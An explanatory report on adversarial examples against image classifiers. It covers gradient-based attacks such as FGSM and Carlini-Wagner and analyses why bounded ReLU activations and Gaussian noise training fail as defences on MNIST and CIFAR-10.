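# Bounded activations and Gaussian noise training as defences against adversarial examples, and how the Carlini-Wagner attack defeats them

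## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what a defence must show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs that look the same to a person after the change but that the classifier no longer labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised correctly and altered them until it labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

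Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used perturbations of the same general kind to lower the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. A perturbation, written δ, is the change that the attacker adds to the original image. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, according to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), and many did not work. Explaining why it is so easy to believe in a defence that does not work requires some arithmetic about how a classifier reaches its answer.

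### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A neural network passes x through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the total, z. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so negative totals become zero and all others stay the same. The ReLU's output has no upper limit, but the bounded ReLU's does.

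The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The classifier chooses the most probable class, which is the class with the largest logit because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. The margin of the correct class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The classifier is right when this margin is positive, so an attacker tries to make it negative. With two classes, a margin of 3 gives the correct class a probability of 95%.

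Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss function J, which measures how badly the network does on an image x with correct label y. The calculus that gives the slope of J with respect to each weight also gives its slope with respect to each pixel. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) points out that an attacker needs only the pixel slopes, which he uses to change the image while leaving the weights fixed.

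Most of the experiments on bounded activations and noise use two small public image sets, each with ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits, each black-and-white and 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, each in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 3,072. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained plain networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, then found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so accuracy on ordinary images does not show whether a network resists attack.

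### How small changes add up

The simplest account of the weakness comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs no deep network at all. Take a linear classifier that separates two digits by the sign of a single score, w·x, where w is a list of 784 weights. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the score moves by w·δ. Suppose he may change each pixel by at most ε. He does the most damage by moving every pixel the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all 784 contributions push the same way. With weights of average size m, the score moves by

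ε · m · n = 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92

A change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels out of 255, and no single pixel contributes more than a trifle. But if the score is the margin from the two-class example above, the margin of 3 becomes −0.92, and the probability of the correct digit drops from 95% to about 28%. (In practice the shift would be somewhat smaller, since a pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way.)

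If the attacker instead chooses the 784 directions by coin flips, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14. The worst perturbation therefore causes a shift 28 times as large as a typical random perturbation of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues found that a trained network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero. A network that copes well with random noise may therefore have almost no resistance to perturbations chosen to fool it, and any defence based on noise has to account for this.

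Researchers disagree about how far the linear picture carries over to deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so within a small enough region around an image its logits are exactly linear in the pixels, and the slopes change at the region's edge. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are linear enough for the arithmetic above to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that this premise is not strictly true. An image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner measured how the attacker's chosen logit rises along the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, and found a correlation above 0.9 with a linear increase. The two results are compatible because the logit's slope can change many times along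 the path while the overall rise stays close enough to linear for an attacker to exploit.

### Measuring the change

The literature uses three distances to measure how much an adversarial example differs from the original image. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line length of the perturbation, √(Σ δᵢ²), and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. These measures can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. Turning one MNIST pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 on all three, whereas changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 1.4 and an L∞ distance of 0.05. Carlini and Wagner consider none of them a perfect match for human perception, and use all three because earlier work did.

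For a linear classifier, unlike a deep network, there is an exact formula for the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. In L2 it is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, the perpendicular distance from the image to the boundary where the score is zero. If the attacker must keep the change to every pixel within a limit, the smallest limit that lets him reach the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation twice that size, which negates the score. In the running example, a margin of 3 puts the boundary 3/2.8 ≈ 1.07 away in L2, or 3/78.4 ≈ 0.038 per pixel.

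### Describing the attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks researchers to state a threat model for every defence, specifying what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Without one, the paper argues, nobody could refute a claim that the defence is robust.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as making the network read a 7 as a 2, and usually needs a larger perturbation. Published distances therefore depend on how the experimenter picked the targets. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between the easiest wrong class for each image, the hardest, and one drawn at random. Distances obtained in different ways should not be compared with each other.

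A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients, but may not need them, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. The attacker can build examples on a separate network and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for one MNIST network with two hidden layers caused a smaller network to misclassify 20.3% of images, while larger Gaussian noise caused it to misclassify none.

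Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume the white-box case, following an old rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones. The converse is false, because a network that resists transferred examples may still fail immediately against an attack that uses its own gradients.

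### Three early attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, turns the linear argument into a recipe. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its signs, and take one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step. On a linear two-class model, this is the worst possible perturbation within the limit. On deep networks it is an approximation, but often a good enough one. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear sums, misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15%.

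The method needs little computation because it calculates the slope only once, at the starting image. If the slope changes along the way, the step goes in a poor direction. If the slope is zero at the start, the method has no direction to follow, even when an adversarial example is nearby.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduces an untargeted attack that approximates the network as linear around the current image and takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary of that approximation. It repeats this until the label changes. The attack tends to find much smaller perturbations than FGSM, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

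The saliency-map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues ranks pixels by how much changing each one would raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores. It changes the highest-ranked pixels, recomputes the ranking, and repeats until the network outputs the target label. On MNIST, it succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

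### Why a failed attack proves little

A defence should increase the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance r, then r is an upper bound on that distance. An attack that finds nothing does not establish a lower bound, because it may have missed examples that exist. Establishing a lower bound requires proving that none of the infinitely many points within a given distance is adversarial, which is hard for networks of useful size. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack within a fixed limit, has the same problem, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true value.

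A weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used different attacks on the same networks to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, as a fraction of the image's L2 length. For one MNIST network, FGSM gave 1.0 and DeepFool gave 0.20. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ordinary photographs, they gave 0.047 and 0.0019, a factor of 25. Part of the gap arises because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so it is poorly suited to finding perturbations with a small L2 length. Still, anyone who had only the FGSM figure would have thought the MNIST network five times as robust as it was.

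Later attacks are stronger, but testing with them can still overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with projected gradient descent, a many-step relative of FGSM, on an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated during the training process). The new attack lowered the measured robust accuracy of the same network by more than 22 percentage points.

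This makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose that FGSM needs twice as large a step to fool a network after a defence is added. The defence may have moved the class boundaries away from the images, or it may have left them in place and spoiled the gradients that FGSM relies on. FGSM's results look the same in both cases, and only a stronger attack can distinguish them. The second case seems to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on gradients that misled the attacker.

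Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. The nearest substitute for a proof is a determined attempt to break one's own defence with attacks designed for it. Failed attacks run at their default settings are only weak evidence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by altering the defended network so that it certainly has adversarial examples within the limit, then running the original attack on it. If the attack cannot find any of them, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

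### The 2017 proposal and the reply

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) sought a defence that added almost no overhead. They replaced the ReLU with a bounded ReLU so that a small disturbance could not grow without limit from layer to layer. They also trained on copies of the images with added Gaussian noise so that the network's confidence would fall gradually around each image. They claimed only that a successful attack would need a perturbation large enough for a person to notice.

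Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) responded with *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They applied their existing attack, an iterative search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, to networks with both bounded activations and Gaussian noise training. It succeeded on every image. Over the first 1,000 test images, with randomly chosen targets, the defence raised the mean L2 distance between original and altered images from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner judged the altered images no easier to spot than those that fooled an undefended network.

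## Capping what each unit can output

The bounded ReLU that Zantedeschi and colleagues put in place of the ordinary one outputs 0 for a negative total, the total itself up to a cap t, and t for anything higher:

fₜ(z) = min(max(0, z), t)

With t = 1, totals of −2, 0.4 and 5 produce outputs of 0, 0.4 and 1, whereas a ReLU would produce 0, 0.4 and 5. The substitution adds no weights and does not change the number or order of the layers, so it requires almost no extra computation.

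### A function made for stable training

Units with bounded outputs are older than this proposal. The logistic sigmoid maps every total into the range from 0 to 1, but its slope, which training depends on, nearly vanishes towards both ends. The ReLU keeps its full slope for all positive totals, but its output has no upper limit. Liew (2016), in *An Efficient and Effective Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Pattern Recognition*, a doctoral thesis from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, counted both properties as faults, because tiny slopes weaken the error signal and unlimited outputs can overflow the computer's number format during training. Liew proposed the bounded ReLU as a compromise, measured how often training became numerically unstable on digits and faces, and reported improvements in stability of up to 100%.

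Zantedeschi and colleagues cite a journal article that Liew published the same year with Khalil-Hani and Bakhteri. Its title refers to "enhanced training stability", meaning that the values computed during training do not grow uncontrollably. A defence instead needs the prediction to stay the same when somebody alters the image.

Most other uses of the function also concern large numbers. According to *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, it later reappeared as ReLUN, apparently invented independently. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025) uses ReLU6, a version with a cap of 6, in networks whose training assigns an energy to each state, because the energy can grow explosively without a bound. *FitAct* (2021) gives each unit its own limit to protect networks against hardware errors. A total above the limit is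 probably faulty, so the unit outputs zero instead.

A limit works well for that last problem because a faulty value is unusually large. An adversarial perturbation, however, can spread over thousands of units while keeping each one within its normal range.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Zantedeschi and colleagues chose the cap because they hypothesised that adversarial examples work by making a small disturbance grow from layer to layer. A small change in the pixels shifts the first layer's outputs a little. Each later layer adds up many of the shifts from the layer before it, and by the last layer the disturbance may be large enough to favour a wrong class.

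Small shifts add up at every layer as they do in a linear classifier. Suppose a unit receives inputs from 100 others, with weights of average size 0.1, and each input shifts by 0.02 in the direction that does the most damage. The unit's total shifts by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2. If 100 such units feed each unit of the next layer in the same way, the shift there is 2, a hundred times the original. Zantedeschi and colleagues add that the softmax amplifies the difference further. The softmax affects the network's confidence in its answer but not the label.

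With a cap of 1, no unit can pass on a shift of 2, but the cap has much less effect on a shift of 0.2. If a unit's total rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the capped unit passes on the whole change, as a ReLU would. If the total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the output changes by 0.1, and if it rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the output does not change. The cap therefore reduces or blocks small errors only in units near or above their ceiling.

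Szegedy and colleagues had already found some evidence against accumulation as the main cause. They measured how much they had to change MNIST training images, as a root-mean-square change per pixel, before a classifier got all of them wrong. The averages were 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, and 0.062 for a linear classifier. The linear classifier has no hidden layers in which an error could build up, and the sigmoid units cannot output more than 1, yet all three failed at about the same distortion.

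The comparison is rough because the linear classifier misclassified 7.4% of the ordinary test digits, against about 1.6% for the sigmoid networks. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 and its test error to 20%. In that experiment, smaller weights made the classifier more resistant but less accurate, without any change to the activation function.

### Choosing the cap

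If t is very large, no total ever reaches it and the network behaves like an ordinary ReLU network. If t is very small, nearly every active unit outputs t, which shows only that its total was positive, so differences between images are lost. A small t also makes training harder, because the function is flat above the cap and an image that pushes a unit there gives no information about how to adjust that unit's incoming weights. Liew describes a similar tradeoff in training, where higher limits let signals propagate better but raise the risk of overflow.

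Zantedeschi and colleagues advise setting the cap t by the range of the inputs, and use t = 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. This is a loose guide, since a unit's total can fall outside the pixel range even at the first layer. Their plain network begins with filters of 8 by 8 pixels, so if each of the 64 weights were 0.1, a fully white patch would give a total of 6.4, far above the cap. How many units reach the cap depends on the learned weights.

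The weights can also undo the cap. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and its added constant by 10, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10, turns a cap of 1 into a cap of 10, because

10 × f₁(z/10) = f₁₀(z)

The definition of the bounded ReLU does not stop training from moving in this direction, so a value of t has a fixed meaning only if something else limits the size of the weights.

### Two bounds on the change in the output

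Zantedeschi and colleagues support the cap with a mathematical comparison as well. For a ReLU network F, they take over a bound from Szegedy and colleagues:

‖F(x) − F(x + δ)‖ ≤ M‖δ‖, where M = M₁ × M₂ × … × M_L

Each factor is the Lipschitz constant of one layer, an upper limit on how much the layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. Szegedy and colleagues derive it from the layer's weights W. Multiplying by W stretches a perturbation by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W lengthens any list of numbers. The ReLU never increases the distance between two totals, so the layer's constant is at most ‖W‖. The factors multiply because each layer acts on the output of the one before.

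Szegedy and colleagues computed limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can amplify a change in its input, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 793,000, so the bound allows a small change in the input to cause a very large change in the scores. They point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out.

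For the capped network Zantedeschi and colleagues give a different bound:

‖F(x) − F(x + δ)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

Here **1** is a list of ones, one per output. If every output lies between 0 and t, no perturbation can change any of them by more than t. They describe this bound as tighter when t is small enough, stress that it does not depend on the learned weights, and conclude from this that the cap makes the network more stable.

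Carlini and Wagner tested the defence by attacking it and did not discuss the bounds. The objections below are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

The right-hand side of the second bound does not contain δ, so it permits the same change in output for a perturbation too faint to see as for one that replaces the whole image. A constant bound therefore cannot express stability against small perturbations, which means that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output.

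The first bound also holds for the capped network. Like ReLU, the capped activation function never increases the distance between two totals, so the derivation by Szegedy and colleagues applies unchanged. The smaller of the two bounds is the effective limit at a given perturbation size, and they are equal when ‖δ‖ = t‖**1**‖/M. Below that size the first bound, which depends on M, is smaller. The cap does not reduce M, because a capped unit is exactly as steep as a ReLU between 0 and t. If no total exceeds t for an image or for nearby images, the capped network and a ReLU network with the same weights compute the same function there and have the same adversarial examples.

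Zantedeschi and colleagues could reply that M is usually so large that the crossing point hardly matters. With t = 1, ten outputs and M = 1,000, the bounds cross at an L2 length of about 0.003, less than one grey step in a single pixel. For any larger perturbation their constant is indeed the lower of the two. But it is still too high to be of use. With ten classes and t = 1,

t‖**1**‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16

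A softmax network outputs probabilities that sum to 1, so two outputs can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, which is the distance between complete certainty in one class and complete certainty in another. This limit holds for every softmax network, with or without a cap. A bound would have to be below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to rule out a change of label, because a change of that size can bring another class level with the right one even when the network starts out completely certain.

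A smaller t does not fix the argument, because the cap applies to the hidden units, and the softmax layer then applies its own weights to their outputs. With t = 0.1, the bound is 0.32. If one hidden unit moves from 0 to 0.1, and its weight for class A exceeds its weight for class B by 100, the margin between the two classes moves by 10, for example from −5 to 5. If these are the only two classes, the probability of A rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and the output changes by about 1.40, more than four times the bound. The formula holds for a layer of capped units, but not in general for the probabilities that a classifier computes from them.

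Capping each unit's output at t limits how much the margin between two classes can change between any two images. The change is at most t times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' last-layer weights. This limit depends on the learned weights and stays the same however small the perturbation is. Guaranteeing robustness to small perturbations requires restricting how steeply the network's outputs change with its input, as networks with an enforced small Lipschitz constant do.

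### The test with a one-step attack

The experiments could support the cap even if the bound does not. Zantedeschi and colleagues compared ordinary and bounded ReLUs on MNIST, in both a plain convolutional network and a residual one. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and a residual network also has a shortcut that adds the output of an early layer to that of a later one.

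They wanted to rule out another explanation, that perturbations work by switching off units needed for the right answer rather than by switching on wrong ones. If so, the shortcut should help, because it carries signals past the silent units, and the cap should hurt.

They attacked each network with FGSM, the one-step method, at ε = 0.1, and also tried each set of altered images on the other three networks. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

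| Attack built on | Plain, ReLU | Plain, capped | Residual, ReLU | Residual, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 73.88 | 90.16 | 89.49 | 88.26 |
| Plain, capped | 94.00 | 87.74 | 90.73 | 90.02 |
| Residual, ReLU | 94.46 | 93.65 | 61.88 | 75.94 |
| Residual, capped | 94.21 | 93.91 | 78.70 | 58.51 |

The white-box results are on the diagonal. The cap raised the plain network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74%, cutting errors by more than half, but lowered the residual network's accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%. The capped plain network also did best of the four at all step sizes up to 0.3.

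Zantedeschi and colleagues took the results as support for error accumulation, because the shortcut had not helped and the cap had not harmed the plain network. They ran their remaining experiments on the plain network only. But if accumulation were the main cause and the cap stopped it, the residual network should have gained as well. The shortcut might have let errors bypass some of the capped layers, but the experiment cannot isolate that effect because the residual network also has different filter sizes and a pooling layer. The loss of about three points may be due to chance, since the table gives a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs.

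The transfer attacks do not support accumulation, although Zantedeschi and colleagues saw them as evidence for it. Both plain networks stayed above 90% even when the attacker's network differed only in its activation function. The uncapped network scored 94.00% on images built on the capped one, while the capped network scored 90.16% on images built on the uncapped one. The uncapped network also scored slightly higher than the capped one against images from the two residual networks. The cap cannot explain the uncapped network's resistance, so the poor transfer must have some other cause.

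*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had earlier reported different results with photographs. It tested networks adversarially trained with a one-step attack, some of which used ReLU6 instead of ReLU. With ReLU6, accuracy on ordinary images stayed within one percentage point of the ReLU networks' accuracy, while accuracy on one-step adversarial images dropped by a few per cent and accuracy on some images from iterative attacks rose. Adversarial training changes the whole network, so the result does not isolate the effect of the cap, but it also does not suggest that a cap reliably helps against one-step attacks.

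### Why a one-step attack may flatter the cap

The slope that FGSM follows is a sum over all the routes from a pixel to the loss, where each route contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, and a bounded ReLU also has zero slope above its cap, so any route through a unit above its cap adds nothing to the sum. If every unit in a layer is either off or above its cap, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

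A perturbation can still change the output of a unit whose total input is above the cap. Take a first-layer unit with a cap of 1, a total input of 1.2 and 64 weights of average size 0.1. Its slope is zero, so it doesn't affect the direction FGSM chooses. But an attacker who moves each of its 64 pixels by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 0.64, and the output drops from 1 to 0.56. An attack that takes many small steps, following gradients through other units, may push the total below the cap, where the slope is no longer zero.

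Liew also proposed a leaky version of the function, which keeps a small slope on both sides of the range, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024). This version would still give FGSM a direction to follow. Zantedeschi and colleagues used the version that is completely flat on both sides.

The gain from 73.88% to 87.74% may therefore reflect spoiled gradients, known as gradient masking, rather than more distant adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner ran their iterative attack on an MNIST network with the cap alone, the adversarial examples it found were on average only about 5% farther from the original images than those for an undefended network. Distance and FGSM accuracy are different measures, but with so small an increase in distance, much of the apparent gain probably came from the weakness of the one-step attack.

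## Training on images with Gaussian noise

The second half of the defence leaves the network alone and changes what it trains on. Ordinary training makes the loss J small on average over the labelled images (x, y). Zantedeschi and colleagues want it to be small on average over noisy versions of those images:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here E is the average over the images and the perturbations δ. Each pixel of δ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adding the noise does not change the label y.

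For a deep network the average over δ has no convenient formula, so they approximate it with N random draws per image:

(1/N) Σᵢ J(θ, x + δᵢ, y)

"Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" uses N = 10, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. It recommends choosing σ to match a perturbation too small to notice. The CIFAR-10 value is close to that, but the MNIST value is about 77 grey levels out of 255, which anyone would notice.

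To show that sampling works, the paper cites Hoeffding's inequality, which it uses to bound the probability that the sample average misses the true one by t or more at exp(−t²N/2σ²). With ten copies and σ = 0.05, the probability of missing by 0.1 or more is at most about two in a billion. With σ = 0.3 the bound is 57%, which guarantees very little. The formula also uses σ, the spread of the pixels, as though it were the spread of the loss. That is justified (up to a factor of 2) if the loss never changes by more than one unit per unit of L2 distance, but the training is supposed to produce this kind of smoothness.

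Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, start from nearly the same objective and doubt that sampling is a good way to reach it. Images have so many pixels that a few draws cover little of the possible noise, and strong noise can lower accuracy on clean images. They replace the average loss with the loss of the network's average output, which they can approximate without sampling. If noise gives a unit's total a mean μ and a standard deviation s, the average output of a ReLU is

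μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and φ is the bell curve itself. They apply the formula at the first ReLU layer and treat the rest of the network as linear, at the cost of one extra pass through the network. The gain in robustness matched that of adding 3 to 21 times as much noisy data. Their target was random noise, so the result concerns the efficiency of noise training and not its strength against an attacker.

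### Reasons for choosing Gaussian noise

Zantedeschi and colleagues present training with Gaussian noise as an alternative to adversarial training. They argue that an adversarial example hardens the network in roughly one direction per image and leaves it easy to fool in the others, whereas random noise samples point in many directions.

Adding noise also takes much less computation than producing adversarial examples. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed one pass through CIFAR-10 at 3 seconds for ordinary training, 3 seconds with one noisy copy per image, and 30 seconds for adversarial training with a ten-step attack. The time saved depends on using few copies, though. Training on ten copies plus the original would make each pass about eleven times as long, or roughly 33 seconds on the same hardware.

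Random noise of any kind moves training images in many directions, but Zantedeschi and colleagues expect Gaussian noise in particular to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from each image. They illustrate this with two artificial datasets of points in a plane, one with a class inside a ring formed by the other class, and one with two interlocking half-moons. They made five enlarged versions of each dataset, one per method, by adding one artificial point for each original point. The methods were FGSM, the saliency-map attack, virtual adversarial training (which looks for the direction that most changes the network's output), uniform noise, and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3. They then trained a small ReLU network on each version and mapped its confidence. Confidence changed most smoothly with Gaussian noise, and accuracy on the original points did not fall.

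There is a sound reason for the preference, which a case with only two training images makes clear. Let image a belong to class A and image b to class B, at a distance D from each other. The noisy copies form a cloud around each. The average loss is lowest when the difference between the two logits at any point x′ equals

(‖x′ − b‖² − ‖x′ − a‖²) / 2σ²

This falls steadily from D²/2σ² at a to −D²/2σ² at b. Uniform noise has a limited range, so the noisy copies of a and b may not overlap, in which case the objective does not constrain the classifier between them.

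The decline is more gradual when D is smaller. With σ = 0.3 and two points 1 apart, as might happen in a toy dataset, the ideal confidence falls gradually from 99.6% at a to 50% at the midpoint. For two images 6 apart, it stays above 99% until 0.07 before the midpoint, then drops sharply to 50%. The toy maps are therefore a poor guide to how confidence behaves among images.

A network that reached this ideal would still be very robust, since its boundary would lie at a distance of 3 from each image. In practice, training only achieves a low average loss, which a network can have even if its boundary passes much closer to the images.

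### The loss-sensitivity table

Zantedeschi and colleagues measured smoothness on MNIST by averaging, over the test set, the L2 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A lower value means small changes to an image alter the loss less.

| Network | Loss sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0609 |
| Feature squeezing (fewer grey levels) | 0.1215 |
| Label smoothing (softened training labels) | 0.2289 |
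| Adversarial training with FGSM | 0.0748 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.0741 |
| Gaussian noise, ReLU | 0.0244 |
| Gaussian noise, bounded ReLU | 0.0753 |

Noise alone cut the sensitivity by 60%. Adding the bounded ReLU tripled it, to 24% above that of the undefended network, so on this measure the cap undid the smoothing from the noise. Zantedeschi and colleagues say only that this value, like those of the two adversarial methods, is close to the undefended network's. They give no figure for the cap without noise, which would help to identify the cause. One possible cause is that a network whose hidden units cannot exceed 1 learns larger weights to reach the same confidence, and so becomes steeper below the cap.

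A weakness of the measure is that it depends on confidence as well as steepness. With two classes, the sensitivity at a correctly classified image is (1 − p) times the slope of the margin, where p is the probability of the correct class. A network with p = 99.9% and a slope of 10 has a sensitivity of 0.01, while one with p = 95% and a slope of 1 has a sensitivity of 0.05, so the first looks five times as smooth. But if the slopes stay constant, the first network's margin of 6.9 falls to zero after a distance of 0.69, and the second's margin of 2.9 after a distance of 2.9. This may partly explain label smoothing's poor score, since it trains the network to be only 90% confident.

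*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the guide to an open-source library from IBM, includes both ideas from the earlier paper. It lists Gaussian augmentation among the defences and loss sensitivity among the metrics. All three people who proposed the defence co-wrote the guide.

### How seldom noise crosses a nearby boundary

Suppose the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one is flat and lies at a distance r from the image. Noise carries the image across only if its component straight towards the boundary is greater than r. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the probability of crossing is Φ(−r/σ).

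| Distance to boundary | Noise crosses it | On CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.05) | On MNIST (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.20 | 1.2 |

The whole noise perturbation is far longer than these distances, typically σ√n, or about 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 network can therefore correctly classify almost every noisy copy of an image at a distance of 2.8 and still have an adversarial example 0.2 away. A perturbation of length 0.2 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers changes each by less than one grey level.

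Training on noisy images does little to push away a decision boundary that the noise rarely crosses. Ten noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images make 500,000 images. If every original had a flat boundary 0.2 away, about 16 of the 500,000 would land on the wrong side. Moving the boundary out to 0.4 would correct those 16, and moving it to 0.8 would correct no more. An attacker who knows the gradient can move an image straight towards the boundary, however rarely random noise crosses it.

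This account is approximate because real boundaries curve, each image has nine possible wrong classes, and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The loss also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, so training may push a boundary somewhat further than is needed to reduce errors alone.

Still, the calculation suggests that the chosen noise levels could correct little. Carlini and Wagner's mean distances for undefended networks with random targets, 2.04 on MNIST and 0.56 on CIFAR-10, are about 7σ and 11σ at the defence's noise levels. Noise practically never moves an image that far in one particular direction. The nearest wrong class is closer than a randomly chosen one, so training with noise could have corrected more there.

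### Adversarial examples and errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same formula in the other direction. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, a flat boundary must lie at the distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away, while the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54. On this account nobody needs a strange boundary, full of hidden pockets, to explain why adversarial examples lie so close. An ordinary flat one with a small error rate in noise is enough.

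Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced an error rate of 1%, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, trained in the ordinary way and with noise of up to σ = 0.4. For CIFAR-10, they also tested an adversarially trained network. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

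On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerable noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The flat-boundary calculation would lead us to expect this from a method that averages over noise.

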